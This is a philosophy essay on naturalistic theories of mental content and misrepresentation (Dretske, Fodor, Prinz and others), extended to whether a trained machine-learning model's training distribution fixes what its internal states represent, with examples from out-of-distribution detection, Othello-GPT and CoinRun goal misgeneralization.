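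A better reply is to distinguish thinking of a dog from judging that one is present. Someone who answers "a dog" to the question about Fido does not come to believe a dog is in the room. Stalnaker's definition is about beliefs, so this answer is not a counterexample to it. A theorist could start with judgements about a person's surroundings and treat *dog* as what "there is a dog in the garden" and "there is a dog on the road" have in common. To separate these judgements from passing thoughts, the theorist could use Fodor's idea that beliefs have a distinctive causal role.

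This still leaves many beliefs unexplained. Tomorrow's rain can't cause today's belief that it will rain tomorrow, and dark clouds don't entail rain, so the belief doesn't meet Stalnaker's definition even in good conditions. Its content would have to come from the contents of its parts, which the theorist would need to explain first.

### Whether a normally formed belief can be false

Even with these replies, normal conditions accounts imply that beliefs formed in normal conditions are always true, so every false belief must have formed in abnormal conditions. Fodor accepted this consequence as a form of verificationism.

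In 1984, Fodor denied that this view leads to idealism and argued that it fits the ordinary idea that a belief is true because it corresponds to the world. On his account, R represents S, and S causes R in normal circumstances, so R is true in those circumstances because S obtains.

This answers the charge of idealism well, but it doesn't show that every false belief has an abnormal history. Someone who systematically mistakes shrews for mice, as in Cummins's example from *Covariance II*, may do so at close range, in good light and with healthy eyes. Fodor would have to count her ignorance of shrews as an abnormal condition, which raises the same difficulty as Boghossian's magpie example.

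### Reliable misrepresentation

Mendelovici describes a more thorough kind of error. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A college admissions test might be reliable without being valid, perhaps because it tracks parents' income instead of aptitude. Mendelovici argues that mental states could have the same combination of features. On the definition in Mendelovici's later paper, a representation of some property reliably misrepresents if

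1. every state that uses it to attribute the property to something is false, and
2. these attributions reliably occur in the same type of circumstances.

Suppose, for example, that nothing is really coloured and surfaces only reflect light in different ways. An experience of a tomato as red would then always be false, even in daylight, but it would still be useful. If your car looks red whenever you see it, you can find it in a car park even if it isn't red. Similarly, even if nothing is really sweet or bitter, tasting sugary things as sweet and many toxic things as bitter helps people choose what to eat. Natural selection could therefore preserve such experiences, whose only fault would be that they were false.

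Mendelovici calls these *clean* cases, and argues that theories based on causation or covariation can't allow for them. On these theories, the conditions in which a state works well also fix its content. If experiences of red are useful because they track how surfaces reflect light, then they represent how surfaces reflect light, and are usually true. A teleological theory could allow for error if our ancestors' world had been coloured and had since lost its colours. But once selection had favoured people whose experiences tracked how surfaces reflect light, their descendants' experiences would represent that instead of colour, and be true again.

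Mendelovici argues only that a theory of content shouldn't settle whether colours are real. If normal conditions fix the content of experiences of red, and those conditions have obtained, then something must have been red. We could then show that colours exist by noticing that we have colour experiences and that they are useful, without examining any objects.

In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga (2014) replies on behalf of theories like Millikan's. These theories allow a toad that grows up in a laboratory, where every small moving thing is a food pellet, to misrepresent pellets as flies all its life. They exclude only cases in which a state represents one property but selection favoured it because of another, and Artiga says that excluding these simply restates the theory. He also thinks it is normal in science to infer that something existed from our having a mechanism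 for detecting it. For example, some researchers doubt that we evolved to fear spiders, because only about 0.1% of the 35,000 kinds are poisonous. They assume that we would have a mechanism for detecting dangerous spiders only if there had been enough of them.

Mendelovici answers that an unacceptable consequence is still unacceptable when it is obvious. Suppose a theory held that people imagine something if and only if it is true. They could then predict the future by imagining it. We would reject the theory for that reason, even though its defenders could say that this is just what it claims. This answer seems right. The inference about spiders is also different, because the researchers have evidence about spiders that doesn't come from a theory of content.

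An actual case would strengthen the objection, and Mendelovici suggests that our experience of heaviness might be one. It helps us recognize a dictionary in the dark, but it may also lead someone to infer that the dictionary would be just as hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps the experience represents heaviness as a property that the dictionary has in itself, when it tracks a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. But the experience might correctly represent how hard the dictionary is to lift *here*, and the mistake might come from a separate belief that this is the same everywhere. Both explanations fit the behaviour. Mendelovici thinks that introspection and evidence from behaviour and the brain could help decide such cases, and that a theory of content should not rule out one of the explanations in advance.

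Visual illusions are a less convincing example. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it than when small ones do. Artiga offers this as a reliable error that his theory can explain, since our perception of size is usually accurate. Mendelovici replies that the same representation of size is true of other circles, so it does not misrepresent every time. *The Skewed View from Here* (2016) argues that some normal visual misperceptions are systematic and widespread, but they would avoid this objection only if the representations involved were never accurate.

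Accounts based on ideal conditions have more room for this kind of error than accounts based on past success. Suppose a factory fits every thermometer with a tube that sits ten degrees too high. On Stampe's account, a reading of 70 still means 70, even if no tube has ever been in its proper place. A theorist could likewise say that a mental state is wrong in all ordinary conditions and would be right only in ideal ones. This doesn't obviously help with colour, since even in better light our experiences would respond only to how surfaces reflect light. The theorist also can't identify the ideal conditions by pointing to occasions when the state was accurate, because there have never been any.

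## The learning period as the condition that fixes content

Fred Dretske's 1981 theory relies on occasions when a state was accurate, namely those on which a person learned to use it. The state acquires its content during this training, which is called the learning period. Suppose a mother teaches her child what a dog is. She points out dogs at close range and in good light, points out cats and horses too, and corrects the child's mistakes. By the end, the child has a brain state D that occurs only when a dog is present. On Dretske's theory, D now means *dog*, and it still means *dog* when something else causes it later.

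Dretske, in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, compares such states to the symbols on a map. Blue ink means water because map-makers use it to carry that information. A careless map-maker may put blue where there is no water, but the ink still means water, so the map is wrong. Nobody assigns meanings to brain states, but Dretske thinks they get them through learning. In his example, a child learns what a bird is by seeing birds and other things and getting feedback on her answers. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry the information that something is a bird, so she falsely believes that the aeroplane is a bird.

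### Dates in place of normal conditions

Stampe and Stalnaker asked what would cause a state under good conditions. Dretske asks what the state carried information about during a particular part of someone's life. If L is the learning period for D, then

P(dog | D, during L) = 1, while P(dog | D, after L) < 1.

Only the first probability matters to D's content. The theorist doesn't have to list the conditions that are good for recognizing dogs, because she can ask what was in front of the child when D occurred between the start and end of the learning period. The teacher chose good light, but only to establish the correlation. Dretske can also explain why D still means *dog* at dusk, since it acquired that meaning earlier and kept it.

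The theory still needs background conditions, because no signal is certain in every possible circumstance. A voltmeter's spring might break, or a prankster might interfere with it. Dretske sets the probability of such things at zero and calls the background we hold fixed the *channel conditions*. He grants that choosing this background involves an "arbitrary or pragmatic element", but thinks our ordinary talk of knowledge contains the same element.

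### When learning ends, and states that nobody learns

Fodor called the proposal "ingenious but hopeless", objecting that there is no moment at which someone stops learning to use a symbol and begins to use it in earnest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word before they settle on one. Suppose a child takes a fox for a dog in March. If her learning period ended in February, this was a mistake. If it ended in April, D occurred without a dog while she was still learning, and Dretske can't say that D acquired the content *dog* in that period. Vagueness is a bigger problem here than in many other useful distinctions, because whether a particular belief is false depends on where the learning period ends.

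Dretske might say that learning ends when D occurs only with dogs. Cummins replies in *Covariance II* that people seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, so on this definition there may be no learning periods. We would also need to know D's content already to know which correlation marks the end of learning, because if only dogs and foxes ever cause D, it correlates perfectly with *dog or fox* from the start.

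Another objection is that if a state can be false only after a learning period, then innate information can never be false. This matters to Fodor, who thinks people have innate information. He adds that Dretske should not want a proposal that separates thoughts sharply from tree rings, which learn nothing. Dretske allows that people may be born with some concepts, so he needs another account of how thoughts that use them can be false. Natural selection might provide one, as it does for the rabbit's alarm on Millikan's theory.

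### The counterfactual objection

Fodor called these objections "limbering up". His main objection applies even if the child learned perfectly and her training ended on a definite date.

1. During training, D occurs when, and only when, a dog is present.
2. Training ends, and a fox in dim light then causes D.
3. The end of training did not change how the child responds to foxes. If this fox had appeared in the same light the day before, it would have caused D then.
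4. The information that D carries depends on what would cause it, as well as on what actually does.
5. So even during training, D was correlated with *dog or fox*, and not with *dog* alone.
6. If training fixes D's content, D therefore means *dog or fox*.
7. The fox is a dog or a fox, so this occurrence of D is true.

By keeping foxes away, the teacher only prevented anyone from noticing how the child would respond to them.

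Dretske could reject step 4, but he relies on the same principle. Fodor cites Dretske's example of someone who learns the concept of water on a planet that has both H₂O and XYZ, but only from samples of XYZ. Dretske holds that her concept applies to both liquids.

Dretske also considers why a child who learns the concept of water does not learn the concept of oxygen, since all water contains oxygen. He answers that we can test her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but do not produce the response she learned to give to water. If her failure to respond to rust can show that her concept is not *oxygen*, even though nobody used rust in training, it is hard to see why her response to a fox can't show that her concept is not simply *dog*.

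A more promising reply is to treat good light as one of the channel conditions. What the child would have done in dim light then doesn't count, and in good light the fox would not have caused D. This deals with the fox at dusk, but not with an animal that she would take for a dog even in good light. It also makes the dates of the learning period unnecessary. If we hold good light fixed, D carries the same information, that there is a dog, before and after training ends. Good light then fixes D's content, as Dretske said the learning period did. *Covariance II* interprets the theory this way. According to Cummins, Dretske really holds that a state means what it would covary with in ideal conditions, and adds the implausible claim that those conditions obtain while people are learning.

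### Whether correction needs a teacher

Fodor suggests that Dretske could reply that training did distinguish dogs from foxes, because the teacher would have corrected the child if a fox had caused D during training, but not if a dog had. Fodor thinks that neither he nor Dretske should accept this reply. Dretske wanted correlations between symbols and the world to determine content. In this reply, the teacher's intention to reward only responses to dogs determines it, so the theory is no longer naturalistic.

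Fodor's objection could be met for corrections that actually happened, because the theory could mention only the teacher's sounds and gestures, even if her intentions were among their causes. But the reply depends on a correction that never happened, and teachers make mistakes. In dim light, the mother might have taken the fox for a dog herself and praised the child. To ensure that she would have corrected the child, we have to either suppose that she saw the fox in good conditions, which brings back normal conditions, now for the mother, or appeal to what she intended to teach.

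Some corrections don't involve anyone's intentions. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, discusses birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul because of a substance in the plants they eat. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but don't store this substance. Suppose a bird learns to avoid monarchs in a place without viceroys, and C is the state that makes it do so. Later it sees a viceroy, and C occurs. If it had met the viceroy during learning, it would have eaten it and found nothing wrong, which would presumably have made it less likely to avoid such butterflies. Eating another monarch would have had the opposite effect. The two counterfactuals differ as the reply requires, and nobody intended to teach the bird anything. (A training loss, the measure of error that guides a machine-learning model's training, also corrects without intending anything, although people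 choose it.)

A mechanism like this avoids Fodor's complaint about intentions, but it may not select the content we expected. The bird's mechanism responds to taste, not species. A monarch that had fed on harmless plants would presumably taste fine and have the same effect on the bird as a viceroy. If corrections fix C's content, then C means something like *foul-tasting thing*. That may be a reasonable content for a bird's state. But for a child's thought about dogs, it is hard to think of anything except other people that would correct her every time she mistook a fox for a dog, and never when she correctly identified a dog.

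### States that control behaviour because of what they indicate

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske made content depend on how a state comes to control behaviour. Stich explains the theory with a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. The rat already has a perceptual state C that *indicates* the light, meaning that C would not occur unless the light were on. At first C has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar. After enough rewards, C comes to make the rat press the bar because C indicates the light. Indicating the light is now C's function, and a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If a blow to the rat's head later causes C when the light is off, C falsely represents the light as on.

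This theory has two advantages over the 1981 theory. First, we can explain the change in the rat without mentioning what anyone wanted to teach it, even though somebody built the box. Second, content has a role in behaviour, since the rat now presses the bar because of what C indicated. On the 1981 theory, a state could have a content without affecting what anyone does.

It is less clear that the new theory escapes the counterfactual objection, because indication also depends on what would happen in other circumstances. Dretske answers that only local circumstances count. He says a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door even if animals press the buttons in other neighbourhoods. Similarly, foxes elsewhere would not prevent D from indicating dogs in a place that has no foxes.

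Stich argues that this leaves some contents indeterminate. A single species of bird might live all across a state where monarchs are found everywhere but viceroys gradually go from common at one end to absent at the other. C would then indicate *monarch or viceroy* at the first end and *monarch* at the second. Stich sees no principled way to say where the change occurs, just as Fodor could not find the moment at which learning ends. If a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, nothing seems to settle whether it has made a mistake.

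A state may also indicate several things at once. In another of Stich's examples, Clyde beats his dog, Fido, when drunk. Clyde also fumbles with the door lock when he is drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears this. Fido's state indicates that there is a certain sound, that Clyde is fumbling with the lock, that Clyde is drunk, and that Fido will get a beating unless he hides. One winter evening, Clyde comes home sober and fumbles because his hands are cold. Fido is wrong if his state means that Clyde is drunk, but right if it means that Clyde is fumbling with the lock. Both facts help to explain why Fido learned to hide, and according to Stich, Dretske gives no analysis of functions that would determine which one the state represents.

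*Covariance II* describes an earlier argument of Dretske's that could help here. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, no fixed set of signs goes with its state throughout its life. Fido might learn to hide when he smells whisky, and later when he hears a car door slam. If his state has had a single function all along, that function is more plausibly to indicate that Clyde is drunk than to indicate any of these signs. The same reasoning suggests that D is about dogs and not about patterns on the retina, since a person can learn to recognize dogs by new patterns. This is a real advantage of appealing to learning, but Cummins points out that it doesn't help with mice and shrews, which are equally far from the animal's senses. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible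 under the laws of nature.

Dretske's strict notion of indication creates another problem. The rabbit's alarm was worth having even though a dog was present only 4% of the times it went off. But it does not indicate dogs in Dretske's sense, so it could not have come to control freezing *because* it indicated them. Dretske's theory, unlike Millikan's, therefore does not allow the alarm to mean that there is a dog nearby.

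### Prinz and the first cause of a concept

The philosopher Jesse Prinz keeps only the beginning of the learning period. Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, states his theory as two conditions. A concept refers to Xs if and only if

1. an X caused the concept to form, and
2. Xs cause the concept to occur in all nearby possible worlds where the person has it.

Prinz calls the X in the first condition the concept's *incipient cause*. This gives him a simple answer to Fodor's objection. A fox might have caused D during training, but a dog caused D to form, so D does not refer to foxes. Prinz doesn't have to assume a teacher or say when learning ends.

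The first condition excludes foxes, but it doesn't exclude more general kinds. Artiga points out that if a monarch caused someone's concept to form, so did a butterfly and an insect, because a monarch is both. Prinz adds a test to separate concepts of kinds from concepts of appearances. If Xs would still cause the concept if they looked different, it is a concept of a kind. The test may show that a concept is about monarchs and not about anything that looks like one. But monarchs, butterflies and insects are all kinds, so the test can't determine which of them the concept is about.

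Prinz's theory also gives great weight to a single occasion. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, imagines someone who forms a concept on seeing a caiman and then applies it to crocodiles for the rest of his life. On Prinz's theory, the concept refers to caimans, so he is wrong every time. Prinz suggests that he now has a different concept, which was first caused by a crocodile. But if the new concept began with the first crocodile, every misapplication would create a new concept, and nobody could ever make a mistake. If it began later, there must be an exact occasion on which applying the concept to a crocodile stopped being wrong. A more natural view is that the concept's meaning changed gradually, which a theory based on first causes can't easily allow.

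The "Swampman" thought experiment raises a difficulty for any account that makes content depend on history. In it, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of an adult human. The duplicate would respond to dogs and foxes just as we do, but it has never learned anything, so its state D has no learning period and no incipient cause. Many people think the duplicate would still have thoughts about dogs. Artiga notes that Prinz's second condition seems designed to allow this, since it concerns only what would cause the concept, but that Prinz's first condition rules it out.

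## What counts as in-distribution for a trained model

Dretske's critics could find no clear end to a child's learning period. The problem is less serious for a machine-learning model, because its engineers decide when to stop changing it and can keep a copy of all its training data. If content depends on the conditions in which a state was learned, a trained model should be an easy case, and its training data are the obvious candidate for those conditions.

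### Training and its distribution

Take a network that sorts photographs by the animal they show. It turns the numbers that make up a photograph into further numbers, layer by layer, and the last layer gives a probability for each label. Adjustable numbers called weights determine the result of each step. Engineers start with photographs x₁ to xₙ and labels y₁ to yₙ. A loss function measures how badly the network does on each photograph, and the training loss is the average:

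training loss = [loss(x₁, y₁) + … + loss(xₙ, yₙ)] / n.

Gradient descent trains a network by making many small changes to its weights, each of which should lower the loss. Nobody programs the network to detect ears or fur. If one of its internal units comes to respond to dogs, it is usually because responding to dogs lowered the loss. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next word of a text.

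Engineers also want a low loss on new photographs, so they treat the training photographs as random draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls later data in-distribution if their inputs and labels have the same joint distribution as the training data, and calls any difference a distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same, as when a network trained on daytime photographs has to label photographs taken at dusk. In a semantic shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, for example because foxes appear where there had been only dogs and cats.

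These definitions compare one whole distribution with another, so they don't determine whether a single photograph is in-distribution. A theorist who wants to say that a photograph of a fox at dusk was an abnormal input needs a further rule for individual inputs.

### The proposal and its two readings

Let D now stand for a distribution instead of a brain state, and let r be a state of the model, such as a certain unit's being highly active. The proposal is that

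r means p if r covaries with p over inputs drawn from the reference distribution D.

To make this exact, we can require that P(p | r, D) ≥ t for some threshold t. If t is 1, r is never false on inputs from D, which implies the implausible view that every error has an abnormal cause. A lower threshold allows some errors on ordinary inputs, but the theorist then has to justify the threshold, and Ryder doubted anyone could do that without assuming the content in advance. *Dog or fox* also meets any threshold that *dog* meets, so the theorist needs a rule for choosing between them, such as preferring the narrower one.

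D also has to include the situations that produced the files, because a file records the colours in a photograph and p is the condition that a dog was in front of the camera. D is therefore a joint distribution over inputs and situations.

D might fix content for either of two reasons. On the *frequency reading*, D matters because it was what commonly happened in training. On the *function reading*, D matters because training kept r for reducing the loss on D, and r means the condition under which it did so. The readings differ for a unit that, like the rabbit's alarm, is usually active by mistake but lowers the loss a great deal when it is correct. Only the function reading allows such a unit to mean the condition under which it lowers the loss.

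### Training as a source of functions

Several philosophers come close to the function reading, although they write about goals and functions rather than reference distributions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training resembles natural selection because it tends to preserve weights that reduce the loss. They think it makes no difference that mutations are random while gradient descent is not. In their view, both processes give us a clear sense of a goal and of "normal versus abnormal pursuit of that goal".

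This seems right about the model as a whole, but a low loss depends on all its weights together. To give r a function of its own, we have to know what r contributed. Engineers can test this by switching a unit off and measuring how much the loss rises on each kind of input. This shows what the unit does now, which is good but not conclusive evidence about why training preserved it.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept that a model trained only to predict words has a function that concerns only language, and that this function seems inadequate to connect the model's states with the world. They look for further functions in fine-tuning, a later stage in which engineers adapt the model to a particular use. In one common method, people rank the model's answers for qualities such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training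 then favours answers that the second model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the function of producing factually correct statements, and misrepresents when it fails to do so.

One difficulty is that the rankings depend on the raters' beliefs. If most raters share a false belief about history, training rewards answers that agree with it. The model's function might then be to produce answers that raters would approve of, and an answer that repeats their mistake would fulfil that function. Truth and approval went together often enough that either could explain the training, just as either *food* or *small, dark, moving thing* could be the content in the frog's case.

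Nicholas Shea's theory also allows learning to supply functions, along with evolution, design and the stabilization of successful behaviour, as Landau and Keren explain. Shea grants that Swampman would at first have no settled contents, but it would begin to acquire them once it interacted with its surroundings and learned from feedback. An untrained model with random weights is in a similar position, except that it can't do anything useful yet.

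Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, thinks that accounts like these start too late. Wu agrees that training can produce *statistical encodings*, states that compress regularities in the data, without any earlier states that have content. But for Wu, a representation must also be able to fail in a way that the system's own organization registers, not just an observer. This is a problem for both readings, because a model usually stops receiving a loss when training ends, so it may contain nothing that registers later mistakes. Wu's requirement is stricter than Stampe's, however, since nothing in Stampe's thermometer registers that its tube has slipped.

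### What the training record settles

A model's training data can be a matter of record, whereas a theorist who appeals to the places where rabbits evolved has to reconstruct them from scattered evidence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models released with all the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of their training. Many companies keep their data secret, but they still used a definite set of files.

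We can list those files without mentioning what any of the model's states mean, so the training distribution avoids definitional circularity. It also seems to avoid explanatory circularity with respect to the model, because the model's states had no content before training that could explain how they came to covary with anything.

The files depend on *people's* thoughts, since people wrote the text and labelled the photographs. This would be a problem for a theory of all content, but it is less of a problem for a theory of what models represent, because most people's thoughts also depend on what others have told them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that few of us have ever been near enriched uranium, yet we can think about it because we learned about it from others. They regard a language model as one more link in such a chain of people learning from others.

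### From a list of files to a distribution

The same training set can fit many distributions. Suppose it consists of a thousand photographs of animals, all taken by day. One distribution that fits them gives each photograph a probability of 1 in 1,000 and everything else a probability of zero, so any new photograph is out-of-distribution. A second covers all daytime photographs of animals, and a third covers photographs of animals at any hour. A photograph of a fox at dusk is an abnormal input under the second distribution, but under the third it is a normal input that happened not to be sampled. The training set alone gives no reason to choose one of these three distributions over the others.

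Engineers can fit a smooth distribution to the data, but they still need a rule for deciding whether a single input is in-distribution. The most permissive rule accepts any input in the distribution's *support*, roughly the region where the probability density is above zero. Another requires the input to have a high density. A third requires it to be *typical*, and *SCOPED* (2025) uses an example like the following to show how being typical differs from having a high density.

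Imagine each input is 100 numbers, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all the numbers are 0, but almost no draws land near that point, because a draw's distance from it is the square root of the sum of 100 squares, which is usually close to 10. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that distance is only one feature we can use to judge whether an input is typical. We could also use the average of the numbers, which is usually close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose we set each rule except the first to accept 95% of draws.

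| Rule | All 100 numbers are 0 | All 100 numbers are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In the support | In | In |
| High density | In | In |
| Typical distance | Out | In |
| Typical average | In | Out |

Another disadvantage of density is that it depends on how we record the data. Suppose the brightness of photographs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every brightness has the same density. If we record the square of the brightness instead, the density is nine times higher at a brightness of 0.1 than at 0.9. Judged by density, dark photographs now seem much more normal than bright ones, even though the photographs haven't changed.

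Li and colleagues also imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the photographs show dogs and half show cats, each breed of cat is on average 100 times as common as each breed of dog. A rule based on breed frequency would then count almost any dog as much more unusual than any cat. An engineer who wants to detect other species can avoid this by modelling only how common dogs and cats are. That is sensible for an engineer, but a theorist of content can't do the same, because she would have to decide that species matters and breed doesn't before she could use the theory to work out whether r is about dogs or poodles.

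Another way to decide which differences matter is to use labels. According to *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), an input is out-of-distribution if its true label is not among the training labels. If those labels are "dog" and "cat", then a fox is out-of-distribution in any light, and a dog at dusk is in-distribution. *COOkeD* (2025) similarly counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier should be able to handle them, but *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts them as out-of-distribution.

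The definition based on labels classifies inputs almost exactly as a normal conditions theorist would like. But it depends on an input's "true" label, which we can't identify without relying on what the label means to the people who use it. It therefore assumes content, whereas the other rules leave a choice. Li and colleagues conclude that the definition of out-of-distribution is "ultimately user-defined". That isn't a problem for an engineer's definition, since users know what they want to detect, but a naturalistic theory of content can't depend on a user's choice.

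### Using the model's own responses

Many detectors use the model's responses to decide whether an input is in-distribution. They calculate a score from the model's confidence or internal activations and reject inputs that score below a threshold. Li and colleagues argue that such detectors measure whether an input produces unusual activations or uncertain predictions, not whether it comes from a different distribution.

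In one experiment, a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown photographs of dogs. Its activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A standard detector scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the training categories, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, confidently classified dogs as trucks.

There may still be a fact to detect when a detector fails, but the failure shows the problem with *defining* in-distribution inputs as those the model handles confidently. Under that definition, the model's most confident mistakes would become part of what its states mean. Dogs would count as normal inputs for the second network, and if enough of them turned up, its state for trucks would come to mean *truck or dog*.

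### Which data, and from which stage

The boundary of the training distribution is harder to draw for large language models because their training text covers so much. *OODBench* (2026) describes the same difficulty for models trained on images and text together, whose categories are so open-ended that nobody can verify that a given one was absent from training. The boundary is clearer when researchers control the data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories. These stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so the researchers could add misspellings and be fairly sure they were new to the model.

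It is also unclear what counts as an input for a model that holds conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists very long texts and conversations with many turns among the changes that language models have difficulty with. Every sentence in such a conversation may be ordinary even if the whole conversation is unlike anything in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the input distribution can depend on the model's own behaviour, because users respond to what the model writes.

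Training also has several stages, each with its own data. The Olmo 3 models first learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and then from 100 billion more that the team chose to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. The next stage used long documents. The team then trained some versions on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours those that score well. In this last stage, the model's own answers are part of the data, so the distribution changes as the weights do.

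The first stage has more tokens than all the others, so on the frequency reading it would determine what r means. The function reading might favour a later stage. If r first helped to predict words in stories and later helped to give correct answers, it has had two functions, and a theorist has to say which one it has now. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that learning from labelled examples and reinforcement learning both satisfy Dretske's criteria for agency, since both teach a system to respond selectively to its inputs. He adds that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to how useful an output is for achieving something further. The stages may therefore differ in the kind of function they provide as well as in their data.

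Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can even acquire functions from the examples in a single prompt, without any change to its weights. If so, the relevant history includes the current conversation, and D can change from one conversation to the next.

People also choose how much of each kind of data to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures of topics, tested them, and used the results to choose a mixture for their large models. The chosen mixture contained far more science and software than the text they had collected. Changing the tests to emphasize mathematics or programming produced a different mixture. They also dropped poor documents and repeated good ones. In one example, the method discards the worst 40% of documents and uses the best 5% seven times.

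D is not arbitrary just because the team could have chosen otherwise. The ancestors of rabbits could also have lived somewhere else, and this doesn't make it arbitrary to appeal to where they did live. Once a model has been trained, its engineers' choices are part of its history. The more serious problem is that the same history can be described in several ways, and these descriptions can assign different contents to the same state.

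### Counting the foxes again

Suppose that a unit is active for 980 dogs and 20 foxes in the training set, and for nothing else. Then

P(dog | r) = 980 / 1,000 = 0.98.

With a threshold of 0.95, r means *dog*. Now leave the weights of the network alone and count each fox ten times as heavily. The probability becomes

P(dog | r) = 980 / (980 + 200) = 980 / 1,180 ≈ 0.83.

This is below the threshold, so r now means *dog or fox*. The network responds to every photograph as it did before, and only the reference distribution has changed. Counting each fox 2.6 times would have been enough to change what r means.

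A defender of the frequency reading can reply that D is the distribution the engineers actually used, and that nobody counted foxes ten times. This rules out the invented weights, but the probability can still depend on how we count the training data. Suppose the fox photographs came from a source that the engineers repeated seven times. The probability is still 0.98 if we count each distinct photograph once, but it is 980 / 1,120, or 0.875, if we count every time training used a photograph. Both figures describe the same training run, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

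She could also give up P(dog | r) and ask how reliably each kind of animal activates the unit, as Rupert's best test theory does. Suppose the training set has 1,000 dogs and 1,000 foxes, and the unit is active for 98% of the dogs and 2% of the foxes. Counting every fox ten times changes neither percentage, which is an improvement over P(dog | r). But if the unit responds to most dogs by day and few at dusk, the percentage for dogs still depends on what share of the dog photographs were taken at each time of day.

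The function reading handles the example better. Suppose that the labels are correct, that each response to a dog lowers the total loss by 1, and that each response to a fox raises it by 1. The unit then lowers the loss by 980 − 20 = 960. With foxes counted ten times, it lowers the loss by 980 − 200 = 780. In both cases the unit is worth keeping because of the dogs and in spite of the foxes, so r can go on meaning *dog*. (If the engineers had really trained with the heavier weights, gradient descent would also have pushed harder against the responses to foxes.)

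This result depends on the labels. If the people who labelled the photographs had mistaken all 20 foxes for dogs, responding to foxes would also have lowered the loss, and there would be at least as much reason to say that the unit's function is to detect dogs or foxes as to say that it is to detect only dogs. The labellers play the role of the teacher in Dretske's theory, and their mistakes can affect the unit's function.

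### Ordinary inputs in an altered network

Stalnaker's normal conditions covered a system's internal state as well as its surroundings, but an in-distribution input doesn't guarantee anything about the model's internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments on Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The researchers then edited the activations for particular squares, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

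Suppose researchers give the model an ordinary game and change its internal state for one square from white to black. The input is in-distribution, but the interference makes the state wrong. The proposal therefore needs a second condition, that the network computes its activations from the input using its trained weights, with no outside changes. This condition is much more exact than "healthy eyes" and uses no semantic terms.

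The second condition may still be too strict. Engineers often round a model's weights to save memory, which changes its activations slightly but usually makes little difference to its answers. As stated, the condition implies that the rounded model is never in normal conditions. The function reading suggests a more lenient version, on which the network works normally as long as r still lowers the loss in the way that led training to keep r.

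## Whether covariation in training selects a single content

Suppose a theorist has settled on one reference distribution D and on what it takes for the network to work normally. On the proposal, an internal state r means p if r covaries with p over inputs drawn from D. This gives r a single content only if one property covaries with r better than all the others. But in most training sets many properties occur together, so a state that covaries with one also covaries with the rest.

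### Properties that coincide in training

If p and q are true in exactly the same cases throughout D, then for every state r,

P(p | r, D) = P(q | r, D).

More training data from the same distribution would not separate p from q, and neither would a more accurate network.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arranged such a coincidence in a video game called CoinRun. The agent, a network that chooses moves, started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It got a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

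An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. It suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Let r be the state that makes the agent head in a certain direction. During training, r covaried equally well with the direction of the coin, of the end wall and of the right-hand side of the screen. Tests with a moved coin can't settle which of these r means, because those inputs were outside D, and the proposal was that normal inputs determine what r means while unusual ones cause errors. If r does mean *the end is that way*, the agent makes no error when it runs past the coin.

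In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. *Yellow* and *line* had coincided perfectly in training, so D can't explain why the agent followed colour more often than shape. The explanation must lie in the network or the training method.

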